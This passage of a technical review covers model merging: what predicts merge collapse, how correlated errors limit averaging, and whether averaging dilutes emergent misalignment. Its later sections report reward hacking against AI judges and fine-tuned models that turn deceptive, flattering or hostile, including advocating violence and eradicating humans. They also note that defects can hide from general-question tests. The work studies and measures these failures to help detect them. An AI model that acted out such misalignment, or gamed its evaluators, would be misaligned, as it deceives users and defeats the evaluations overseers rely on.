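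Lee and colleagues evaluated 22 such merges, each of two to eight models, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They measured average accuracy on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and school mathematics. They called a merge destructive if its accuracy fell more than 10 points below the base model's or if it became extremely bad at predicting ordinary text. Seven merges were destructive. The other 15 scored at most a point below the base, and some scored above it. The table shows all seven destructive merges and three harmless ones.

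| Constituents | Score × 1,000 | Base | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese and biomedicine, 1.5 billion parameters | 5.19 | 56.1 | 35.8 |
| Mathematics and code, 1.5 billion | 4.94 | 56.3 | 37.1 |
| Mathematics and code, 7 billion | 4.25 | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| Reasoning and code, 7 billion | 4.24 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Grading of mathematical steps and code, 7 billion | 4.17 | 68.1 | 53.7 |
| Mathematics and finance, 7 billion | 0.653 | 68.1 | 37.0 |
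| Code and instruction-tuned code, 7 billion | 0.190 | 68.1 | 39.3 |
| Harmless: DeepSeek mathematics and chat, 7 billion | 0.228 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Harmless: mathematics, code and instructions, 7 billion | 0.042 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| Harmless: eight models trained with one recipe, 7 billion | 0.003 | 68.1 | 68.0 |

Merging Qwen2.5 mathematics and code models with 7 billion parameters caused a severe collapse in performance. The merged model scored 49.5 on the six benchmarks, well below the base and the two specialists, which scored 61.5 and 64.8. On school mathematics problems, the merged model scored 22.0 percent, compared with 82.8 for the base, 84.4 for the mathematics specialist and 81.8 for the code specialist.

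Lee and colleagues used the first nine merges to set a threshold of 1.9 on the scale in the table. It caught five of the seven destructive merges without a false alarm. They fixed the threshold before making 14 predictions about new merges, and 12 were correct.

That record is less impressive than it sounds. Predicting "harmless" every time would have been right for nine of the 14 merges. Of the three collapses the score correctly predicted, two involved the Qwen2.5 code specialist, which had already been part of a collapsed merge among the first nine, and Lee and colleagues had trained the third pair themselves to push it over the threshold. They also computed scores for 28 public pairs without a code specialist, and all were below half the threshold. The evidence that a high score means collapse therefore comes from a few heavily trained models.

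### The collapses that the score missed

The two cases that the score missed are better evidence about the cause than the five it caught. One merged the code specialist with its own instruction-tuned version. Variance is low when the merged models agree, however far they have moved from the base, and these two had moved far in similar directions. Only 1.3 percent of the variance came from changes of opposite sign. The merge was therefore close to the base model moved partway towards the code specialist, but it scored only 39.3, while the specialist scored 64.8.

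Sign conflict can't explain that collapse. The base and the code specialist may be in different loss basins, with a barrier between them, or the half-changed feed-forward layers may no longer have worked with the unchanged attention layers. Lee and colleagues did include the attention layers in some merges of the mathematics and code models but reported no such test for this pair, so the second explanation hasn't been ruled out.

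The merge of mathematics and finance models was similar, with 3.6 percent of the variance due to opposite signs. Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem, because this merge collapsed at a score of 0.653, while a merge of less heavily trained Japanese and biomedical models scored 0.699 and was harmless.

Lee and colleagues also tried replacing the variance in their score with P, the total size of the changes, or with S, the size of the average change. Both separated the destructive merges from the harmless ones in all 22 cases, and the smallest value for a destructive merge was more than 20 times the largest value for a harmless one. S reflects how far the merged model ends up from the base, so distance from the base predicted collapse better than disagreement between the constituents did. But they found this after they knew the outcomes, and they used the variance for their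 advance predictions.

Measures of sign disagreement did worse than guessing at telling destructive merges from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues scored each measure by how often it was higher for a randomly chosen destructive merge than for a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measure would score 1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Variance | 0.98 |
| Total size of the changes | 1.00 |
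| Size of the average change | 1.00 |
| Overall disagreement, averaged over layers | 0.08 |
| Share of the variance due to opposite signs | 0.25 |

Overall disagreement here is 1 − S/P. In the main mathematics and code merge, it matched the share of conflicting signs almost exactly from layer to layer. Destructive merges usually had less overall disagreement than harmless ones.

This doesn't mean that sign conflict protects a model, because two features of the comparison bias it toward that result. One is the number of models. For K unrelated task vectors of equal length, S/P is about 1/K, so disagreement rises from a half with two models to seven-eighths with eight. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned eight models with the same recipe and merged two to eight of them. The share of the variance due to opposite signs rose from 34 to 70 percent, but every merge stayed within a point of the base.

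The other feature is the rule that shortens every task vector to the length of the shortest. When Lee and colleagues added an instruction-following model to the mathematics and code specialists, the share due to opposite signs rose from 29 to 44 percent, but the score fell a hundredfold and the merge became harmless. Using three models and a smaller coefficient would have reduced the score by less than half, so most of the fall probably came from shortening the two large task vectors to match a much smaller one. Such a merge may be harmless because it hardly changes the base model.

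### Whether curvature improves the prediction

In theory, the length of a change should only roughly predict how much it harms a merge, because a long change in a flat direction doesn't raise the loss, while a short one in a steep direction can raise it a lot. The angle between two task vectors doesn't determine the result either, since curvature along each can make perpendicular vectors merge badly or parallel ones merge well. A measure that includes curvature should therefore predict better than distance alone.

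In Moayedikia's test on real language models, the interference functional predicted the extra loss from merging less well than the squared distance between the merged model and the constituent did. He fine-tuned BERT on four language tasks and merged five pairs of the resulting models with four methods and two coefficients, repeating the experiment with three random seeds, for 240 evaluations in total. The functional had a rank correlation of 0.30 with the actual loss, compared with 0.39 for squared distance. Distance also did better in each seed and with each of the four methods.

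Much of the correlation came from the merge coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.5, the merged models had about the same loss on average as their constituents, while at 1 their loss was 0.70 higher. The functional had no significant correlation with the outcome within either setting.

Moayedikia estimated the curvature from running averages of squared gradients, which the training algorithm already keeps, because computing the true curvature is impractical for a model of this size. The estimate may have been too rough, or the valley approximation may fail over such distances, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In 73 of the 240 evaluations, the merged model had a lower loss than the constituent, which is impossible if the constituent is at the bottom of its valley.

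### How training makes the changes larger

If large changes cause collapse, training two mergeable models for longer should eventually make them unmergeable. Lee and colleagues tested this by continuing to train two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts.

At the first learning rate, the pair's score grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, just as a random walk's typical distance from its starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. After each model in the pair had trained on a billion tokens, the merged model scored 55.4 and the base model 56.1. If the trend had continued, the pair would have crossed the threshold at about 7.5 billion tokens and reached the range of the known collapses at about 36 billion.

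Lee and colleagues then raised the learning rate fivefold and trained for roughly another billion tokens. Both specialists got better at predicting text in their own field, with perplexity falling from 16.7 to 12.2 for Japanese and from 7.2 to 7.0 for biomedicine. But their merge dropped to 35.8, as the score had predicted. This is good evidence that improving the specialists can ruin their merge. It doesn't show that longer training alone would have been enough, because a higher learning rate can also move models into separate basins.

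Experiments on overtraining support the same conclusion. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* fine-tuned image and language models for 2 to 2,048 steps and found that overtrained models merged worse, whether training changed all the weights or used LoRA. Undertrained models merged with simple task arithmetic did better than longer-trained models merged with TIES, which resolves sign conflicts, so training length mattered more than resolving those conflicts.

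Longer training doesn't isolate the effect of size, however, because it also changes what the models have learned. Kozodoi and colleagues, for example, attributed the damage in their merges of overtrained models to noise specific to each model.

### Shrinking the change without altering its signs

Lee and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the same constituents and varying only the length of the merged change. For the Qwen2.5 mathematics and code models, they multiplied the whole average by a single number, which kept every sign and every proportion between weights the same. In the table below, a length of 1 is their full average, and the length for the other methods includes any coefficient applied afterwards.

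| Merge | Length of the change | Mean of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 68.0 |
| Average, shrunk to about one percent | 0.01 | 68.1 |
| Largest 0.1 percent of the average changes only | 0.06 | 63.4 |
| Average × 0.3 | 0.30 | 63.4 |
| TIES × 0.5 | 0.40 | 61.1 |
| Model Stock | 0.46 | 53.2 |
| Average × 0.5 | 0.50 | 49.5 |
| Average × 0.7 | 0.70 | 35.1 |
| Average × 1 | 1.00 | 28.8 |
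| SLERP | 1.27 | 30.0 |
| DARE × 0.5 | 1.4 | 30.0 |

Across quite different methods, longer changes to the weights mostly gave lower scores, until the models did little better than guessing. DARE is a useful comparison because its expected change to each weight is the same as averaging's, but its overall change is almost three times as long. DARE scored 30.0, compared with 49.5 for averaging.

Changes concentrated in a few weights did more damage for their length than changes spread over many. The merge that kept only the largest 0.1 percent of the average changes scored the same as one whose changes were five times as long but spread over nearly all the weights.

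Lee and colleagues' repair method, PRISM, also shrinks the average, but less evenly. In each layer, it subtracts a threshold from the size of every average change and sets anything smaller than the threshold to zero. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, a change of +0.5 becomes +0.2 and one of −0.2 becomes 0. The actual threshold is about six times the typical spread between constituents. That would remove nearly every change, so PRISM keeps at least 0.1 percent of the weights in each matrix. The result is about 2 percent as long as the plain average.

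PRISM brought five of the seven collapsed merges back to within half a point of the base. It left the other two unchanged because less than a tenth of their variance came from opposite signs, which is below the score's threshold for changing the average.

A merge can avoid collapse in this way without combining the specialists' skills. On a test of harder mathematics problems, the base scored 38.2 percent, the mathematics specialist 53.6 and the PRISM merge 30.2. On HumanEval, a programming test, PRISM scored 65.9 percent to the base's 62.8 in one test format, but 51.2 to the base's 56.7 in another. Shrinking the average evenly to the same length produced a model almost indistinguishable from the base. Other methods also stayed at or near the base. A greedy soup included neither specialist, and a method that tunes its coefficients on unlabelled text worked best when the merged change was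 cut to a tenth.

Making the changes smaller during training involves the same compromise. On a small classification problem, Moayedikia penalised fine-tuning for moving away from the base. On one task, a strong penalty reduced the loss added by merging from 0.187 to 0.011, but the fine-tuned models had also learned less. Across both tasks, the best penalty lowered the merged model's loss only from 0.928 to 0.923, and stronger penalties made it worse.

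### When opposing changes keep a merge safe

Hitit and colleagues' study of public fine-tunes suggests that cancellation can make a merge more stable. They found that the task vectors for each base model were nearly orthogonal overall, but individual layers often pointed in the same or opposite directions. When they averaged twelve of these vectors, much of the change cancelled and the merged model stayed close to the base.

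Scaling matters here too. They call their method task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1, but their software divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models, so the result was a plain average. Multiplying this average by anything from 0.1 to 1.9 barely changed accuracy. Accuracy dropped when they multiplied it by 10, which gives each of the twelve task vectors a coefficient of about 0.83. When they turned off the division and added the task vectors directly, accuracy fell quickly even at ordinary coefficients.

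TIES was more fragile. As its coefficient rose from 0.1 to 1.9, the merged change grew longer and accuracy fell steadily. Hitit and colleagues suggest this is because TIES prevents cancellation. The changes to a weight that survive its trimming and sign election all have the same sign, so they add up. If the constituents don't share a skill, the surviving changes may be mostly large, unrelated disturbances. The growing length of the merged change supports this hypothesis.

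The table shows their main comparison, in which TIES had a coefficient of only 0.1. The results are averaged over the four base models, and changes in accuracy are in points on 16 benchmarks.

| Models merged | Averages better than the base (%) | Mean change | TIES merges better than the base (%) | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | −0.02 | 78 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 88 | +0.50 | 85 | +0.14 |
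| 6 | 100 | +0.74 | 87 | +0.18 |
| 8 | 100 | +0.87 | 85 | +0.17 |
| 10 | 100 | +0.93 | 80 | +0.17 |
| 12 | 100 | +1.02 | 75 | +0.13 |

Only a quarter of the individual fine-tunes beat their base model, and on average the fine-tunes were 1.11 points worse than the base. Yet averaging the weights of twelve of them gave a model about a point better than the base. For three of the four base models, the averaged model also beat the best single fine-tune. One would expect this if the fine-tunes shared some improvements and had many separate errors.

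Hitit and colleagues also measured how far each method moved the model from the base. Averaging, TIES and Model Stock kept it close. TSV-Merge and Iso-C, which rebuild the merged change from its main directions, moved it several times further. Although both were designed to reduce interference between tasks, they scored 2.36 and 5.36 points below the base when merging twelve models. They also alter the direction of the merged change, so its size may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

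In a smaller test, Hitit and colleagues merged three mathematics and three medical fine-tunes of Qwen3. At the 8-billion-parameter size, the merge of all six did about as well in each field as a merge of only that field's three models. They take this as evidence that models with clearly separate roles hardly interfere. But both merges may have stayed near the base model, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the individual models' skill survived.

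### The case for resolving sign conflicts

Defenders of sign-based methods can reply that collapse is the wrong test. TIES is meant to preserve what specialists have learned, and a merged model can lose all of those skills while still matching the base on general benchmarks. Lee and colleagues would call such a merge harmless. In the two-model formula, opposite changes of equal size cancel everything that fine-tuning gained. Sign conflict could therefore be an important cause of lost skills even if it seldom makes a model worse than its base.

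The anti-predictive result is also weaker evidence against TIES than it appears, because it compares merges whose scores differ more than a thousandfold, and differences in size could easily hide the effect of signs. A developer usually has a fixed set of constituents and wants to know whether resolving their conflicts helps. When Lee and colleagues compared methods on the same constituents with the same coefficient, TIES beat the average each time the average collapsed.

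| Mathematics and code constituents | Average × 0.5 | TIES × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 49.5 | 61.1 |
| 7 billion, instruction-tuned | 56.0 | 61.9 |
| 1.5 billion, instruction-tuned | 37.1 | 42.6 |

Part of this advantage comes from size, because in the first comparison the TIES change was 80 percent as long as the average. Multiplying the average by 0.4 would give it the same length. Lee and colleagues didn't test that value, but interpolating linearly between their results at 0.3 and 0.5 gives about 56.5. By this rough estimate, length explains seven of the 11.6 points that TIES gained. The other four or five points could come from resolving sign conflicts or from dropping small changes, since TIES does both.

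TIES also did better in Hitit and colleagues' results for pairs of models, beating the base in 78 percent of cases, compared with 49 percent for averages. This may be because TIES used a much smaller coefficient, which makes a merge less likely to do harm but also less likely to bring a large gain.

The best evidence that signs matter is still Yadav and colleagues' experiment with signs taken from a jointly trained model. Having the right signs helped a good deal, but the joint model may also have given TIES information about which changes were useful, which the constituents' own signs don't contain. None of these studies varied sign conflict while keeping the constituents' skills and the length of the merged change the same, which is necessary to settle how much sign conflict itself contributes.

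## Whether the defects of different fine-tunes are independent

Averaging ten fine-tuned models cuts the variance of their random errors to a tenth only if those errors are independent. Fine-tunes of one base model start from the same weights and often learn from similar data, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Even a moderate correlation removes most of the benefit of adding models.

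### What correlation does to an average

Take a single weight in K fine-tuned models, and let the disturbance in each have variance v, as before. Suppose now that any two disturbances have correlation r, which makes their covariance rv. The variance of the sum is K variances plus one covariance for each of the K(K − 1) ordered pairs:

Kv + K(K − 1)rv.

Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average,

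v(r + (1 − r)/K).

If r is zero, the variance is v/K again. If r is positive, adding models shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below rv. Averaging ten models with r = 0.3 gives a variance of 0.3v + 0.07v = 0.37v, compared with 0.1v for independent errors.

| Models averaged | Variance left if r = 0 | Variance left if r = 0.3 | Equivalent number of independent models if r = 0.3 |
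|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00v | 1.00v | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.50v | 0.65v | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.20v | 0.44v | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.10v | 0.37v | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.01v | 0.31v | 3.3 |

The last column is K/(1 + (K − 1)r), which can't exceed 1/r. The first ten models are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding ninety more raises that number by about 0.5.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies the same formula to groups of AI evaluators, with r as the share of error variance that comes from mistakes common to the whole group.

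The same reasoning applies to outputs, where researchers usually measure errors. In Ramé and colleagues' formula for soups, the covariance of the models' predictions corresponds to rv. If all the models make identical predictions, the covariance equals the variance and averaging has no benefit.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Much of the evidence on correlated errors comes from language models that grade other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine such judges had a mean error correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on the same 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Their errors correlated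 at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate their shared errors.

Other tasks give similar results. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models,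 even when their companies and architectures differed, so independent errors may become rarer as models improve.

Most of these comparisons involve models with different origins, and fine-tunes of one base probably share more mistakes. But one can't use these correlations directly as r in the formula, because only the correlation between the new mistakes that fine-tuning introduced matters for merging. Models also tend to fail together on questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and fine-tunes inherit faults from the base. Those inherited faults are not defects in the sense used here, and no average of task vectors would remove them.

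### Where shared defects come from

One source of shared defects is a common base model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, isolated its effect using reward models. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences. The 25 reward models at each size were about equally accurate on held-out preferences. But when one was used to pick the best of several answers, reward models from the same pretrained copy scored that answer higher than those from other copies did. Models with a common base therefore tended to overrate the same answers.

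Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy make more similar errors, and combining the scores of five of them worked less well than combining five with different pretraining. When the largest reward models chose among candidate summaries of Reddit posts, the chosen summaries beat those of the original language model 90.0 percent of the time with different pretraining, 87.3 percent with shared pretraining, and 85.3 percent with a single reward model. Weight averaging can't get the benefit of different pretraining, because models pretrained separately don't average well.

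Even reward models with different pretraining shared defects. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against five of them, about half of its answers became lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. The preference data slightly favoured longer summaries and copying, and training exaggerated both. The shared defects most likely came from the preference data, which all five reward models had learned from.

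Overlapping data can also hide defects during evaluation. Eisenstein and colleagues judged the results with two larger models, one fine-tuned on the same preference data as the reward models and one not trained on that data. They found more reward hacking with the second.

These experiments are from 2023 and used small models, but newer work is consistent with them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the average score from four evaluators: the model itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first but fell with longer training, while the average score kept rising.

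Reward models are an especially hard case because training searches for answers that they overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if a system picks the highest-scoring of N answers, the expected overrating can be as large as √(2V ln N), apart from any constant offset, where V is the variance of the averaged error. This bound, which assumes that very large errors are rare, is about 2.9 standard deviations for 64 answers. Averaging more reward models can lower V only to the variance of the error they share, which the search can still exploit.

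Shared labellers may also give different fine-tunes the same defects, though the evidence is less direct. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and then had to justify their choice. On some trials, the screen showed the rejected answer as their choice, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. Wu argues that context shapes such judgements, so label errors follow patterns and averaging won't remove them as it would random noise. The experiment shows that people's choices are unstable, but not that different people err in the same direction.

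Another of Wu's results suggests that even random label errors can produce a shared defect. He trained reward models on data with some of the labels randomly swapped. With half of them swapped, the labels carried no information about quality, yet the correlation between a reward model's score and an answer's length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. If separately trained models all learn to score longer answers higher, averaging them will preserve that bias.

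Finally, models can pick up the same shortcut because it is the easiest to learn. When Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries for factual consistency, every reward model gave higher scores to short ones with fewer numbers, which contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Combining reward models helped little, and different pretraining made almost no difference. In Zaman and colleagues' experiment on planted shortcuts, averaging two models also kept the shortcut that both had learned.

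### Emergent misalignment

In these examples, the models learned from the same data or were rewarded for the same thing. Emergent misalignment is a harder test of independence, because models trained on different subjects can develop similar faults. It occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect after fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humans. Other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports.

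If each of these datasets changed a model differently, averaging might dilute those changes. If they all strengthened one tendency already present in the base model, the fine-tuned models would share the defect even though their training examples covered different subjects.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found evidence of a common tendency in medical, financial and sports fine-tunes of one 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Fine-tuning had shifted all three models' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) in much the same direction. The shifts had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical directions, compared with 0.11 for random changes of similar form.

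Nadaf also looked for this tendency in the model before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the same answers through it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. Blocking those differences throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking random directions in the activations left it at 27.5 percent. This suggests that fine-tuning draws on something already in the base model, which would explain why separate fine-tunes converge. But blocking the differences also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the intervention may have been broader than intended.

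### The October 2026 test of attention heads

Similar activations don't show that the same parts of the network produce them. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for common parts in October 2026. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model separately on medical, financial and sports advice, then studied its attention heads, small units that move information between tokens. Their procedure had four steps:

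1. For each fine-tune, find the direction that separates its activations on misaligned answers from those on aligned ones, using 50 pairs of answers.
2. Copy one head's output from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measure how far this moves the base towards that direction. Repeat for 368 heads and rank them.
3. In the fine-tuned model, replace the outputs of the top five heads with those of the base, and count the misaligned answers.
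4. Transplant the outputs of heads that rank highly in every fine-tune from one fine-tuned model to another, and measure whether they have the same effect there.

Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Any two models shared seven of their top ten heads, compared with an average of 0.3 under random selection. The third step produced these rates of misaligned answers, in percent.

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
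|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

The selected heads clearly contribute to the misbehaviour, but two of the five differ between models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the three that all the models share.

The same head appearing in each list shows only where an influence enters the network, because all three models inherited their heads from one base and a head can serve several purposes. The transplants are better evidence of shared function. Haseeb and Tahir measured how strongly each model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one, and how much of the three heads' effect on that preference a transplant restored. Heads from the financial and sports models restored 98 to 119 percent of the effect in the other models. Heads from the medical model restored 59 percent in the financial model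 and 83 percent in the sports model. The heads are therefore partly interchangeable, at least on the nine prompts tested, whose answers all came from the medical model.

Even this doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the same weights. A head's output depends on everything earlier in the network, so it can change even when the head's own weights do not. Only averaging the weights of such models can show whether the misbehaviour survives.

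### Evidence that the defects differ

Nadaf studied the same three kinds of advice as Haseeb and Tahir, which may have made the models look more alike than misaligned models generally are. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of data. On a scale from −1 to 1, the misalignment directions of medical and financial fine-tunes had a similarity of 0.77, but those of medical and insecure-code fine-tunes had a similarity of −0.04. Format accounted for part of the difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as computer code, the similarity between the two versions was only 0.46.

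They then removed directions from a medical fine-tune that gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3 percent. A correction for one misaligned model can therefore make another more misaligned.

The behaviour also varies. In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues published a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and scored each behaviour as a share of the possible worsening, where 0 means no change from the model before fine-tuning and 1 means the worst possible result. They also calculated the usual single misalignment rate for each fine-tune, based on eight open questions.

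The single rate correlated well with the overall amount of misbehaviour (rank correlation 0.84), but it often did not show which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of zero but worsened discrimination by 0.18.

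These results don't contradict the evidence for a common mechanism, because models can share part of a defect and differ in the rest. Averaging would keep the shared part and dilute the rest. Deception is a candidate for the shared part, since it was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. The benchmark can't establish this, because many of its pairs have different base models, and each fine-tune used only one random seed, so some of the differences may come from randomness in training.

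Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. Only two models showed significant emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three others showed it with just one. Both runs made those three more misaligned too, but only one of the two increases was statistically significant for each model. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, worsened by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale in one run and 2.06 in the other. The runs differed in how bad the defect was, and averaging their weights would probably give an intermediate level of misalignment.

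### Measuring independence before a merge

A developer can estimate how independent a set of defects is by running the base model and all the constituents on the same questions with known answers. Discarding the questions that the base model gets wrong leaves mostly mistakes that fine-tuning introduced. The mean correlation of these mistakes between constituents gives the equivalent number of independent models. Kim and colleagues' measure also helps, because two models that give the same wrong answer are more likely to share a defect than two that merely fail on the same question. Domingues and colleagues' results suggest doing this separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

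Testing whether the defects are independent requires known answers because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, disagreement among the constituents can't reveal an error they share. If three reward models all give a response 8 points, it may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all three may overrate it by 3.

When another AI model supplies the reference answers, its mistakes make every constituent seem wrong in the same way, which exaggerates the shared error. Afrin and Shihab address this by using two unrelated standards, such as an exact checker and a separate AI judge, and calculating how the errors measured against one vary with those measured against the other. If the standards' own mistakes are independent, they don't bias the result.

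Even if the models' failures have a low mean correlation, the models may still all fail together on a few inputs. A hidden trigger shared by every model would cause this.

### Why orthogonal task vectors are not enough

Comparing task vectors is much easier than testing behaviour, and Wortsman and colleagues found that soups gain more when the angle between task vectors is wider. But near-orthogonal task vectors don't guarantee independent defects, partly because a defect can be a small part of a large change. Suppose ten task vectors have length 1 and all contain the same component of length 0.1, while the rest of each is unrelated to the others. The cosine between any two is 0.01, so they are nearly orthogonal. Averaging shrinks the unrelated parts to about 0.31 but leaves the shared component at 0.1, so the shared component rises from 10 to 30 percent of the vector's length.

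Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. The earlier example network multiplies a signal by two weights in a row, both equal to 1 in the base. If one constituent raises only the first weight to 1.5 and another raises only the second, their task vectors are orthogonal, but both models make the output 50 percent too large. Averaging them makes this defect slightly worse, with an output 56 percent too large.

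*Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) gives a proof that near-orthogonal changes keep functions separate, but the proof assumes that a layer's inputs are spread almost evenly in all directions. Suppose one model changes a unit's two weights by +1 and +1, and another changes them by +1 and −1. These changes are orthogonal, and their effects are uncorrelated over evenly spread inputs. But if the second input is usually zero, both models usually change the output by the same amount.

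*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) treats orthogonality as a sign that a network handles tasks separately, not as the cause. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) measures the separation directly, by checking how much adding one task vector changes the outputs on another task's inputs. This is a better test of interference between skills than orthogonality, but it covers only inputs from the chosen tasks, and emergent misalignment appears on inputs outside those tasks.

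## Whether averaging spares the behaviour one wants to keep

Even if the fine-tuned models' defects are fully independent, averaging may weaken useful skills along with them, because it shrinks every change the models don't share by the same factor.

Averaging can still be selective in two situations. In the first, the averaged models share the wanted behaviour but not the defect, as Zaman and colleagues' film-review classifiers did. In the second, averaging dilutes both behaviours equally, but only one stops working. Testing the second requires a model that learned two separately measurable behaviours in one round of fine-tuning.

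### Two behaviours from one fine-tune

Models with emergent misalignment meet that requirement, and Zhou and Rodolà (2026) merged several of them in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*. They used LoRA fine-tunes of two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, with separate fine-tunes of each on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice. The trained behaviour is giving bad advice on the subject of the training data, and the emergent behaviour is giving misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

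Each behaviour had a set of eight questions, matched so that only the subject differed. For example, a general question about the model's wishes had a medical counterpart set in a hospital. Another AI model judged the answers, and the score is the share of coherent answers it rated as misaligned. Both behaviours are unwanted here, but the comparison still shows whether two products of the same fine-tuning weaken together.

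Zhou and Rodolà merged two models at a time and varied the partner's share, w, so the merged change was

(1 − w)τ₁ + wτ₂.

In the main experiments they scaled the partner's task vector to the same length as the first model's, so that a given share meant the same amount of dilution with any partner. They then calculated how much of each behaviour remained:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (original score − base score).

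The table shows the percentage of the emergent behaviour that the merged model retained. Where both original models were misaligned, 100 percent means the merged model's misalignment equalled the weighted mean of the two models' misalignment.

| Partner's share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
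| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging the two misaligned models removed almost none of their general misalignment, even though one had learned from medicine and the other from finance. The studies of shared activations and attention heads did not test averaging, but this result supports their conclusion that such models share a defect.

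When the other model was harmless, averaging reduced the misalignment much faster than it reduced the change in the weights. At equal shares, half of the weight change remained but only about 1 percent of the misaligned behaviour. Memorised text in GPT-2 faded roughly in proportion to its share, so general misalignment behaves more like a hidden trigger that needs a certain strength to work. Zhou and Rodolà merged no more than two models, but each model's share in a plain average shrinks as more are added, so an unshared defect of this kind would probably remain absent in a larger merge.

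### The emergent behaviour fades first

Averaging with a harmless model reduced the general misalignment more than the bad advice the models had been trained to give. When the harmless partner had 40 percent of the weight, the Qwen medical model kept 37 percent of its trained behaviour and 10 percent of its emergent behaviour. Across four misaligned models and seven shares, the models kept significantly less of the emergent behaviour than of the trained behaviour in 22 of 28 comparisons, and significantly more in none. Most of the other six comparisons were at the ends of the range, where both behaviours were either barely diluted or nearly gone.

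Zhou and Rodolà repeated the test on Llama with a mathematics fine-tune and a retrieval fine-tune as partners, and again found no reversals. Moving the judge's cut-off for a misaligned answer didn't change the order either. But the gap between trained and emergent behaviour varied in size. When a random change had a quarter of the weight, the Qwen medical model kept 67 percent of its trained behaviour and 38 percent of its emergent behaviour, while the Qwen financial model kept 88 and 87 percent, respectively.

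Someone who merges a suspicious medical model with harmless ones and then tests the merged model only on general questions may conclude that it is safe, even though it still gives dangerous medical advice.

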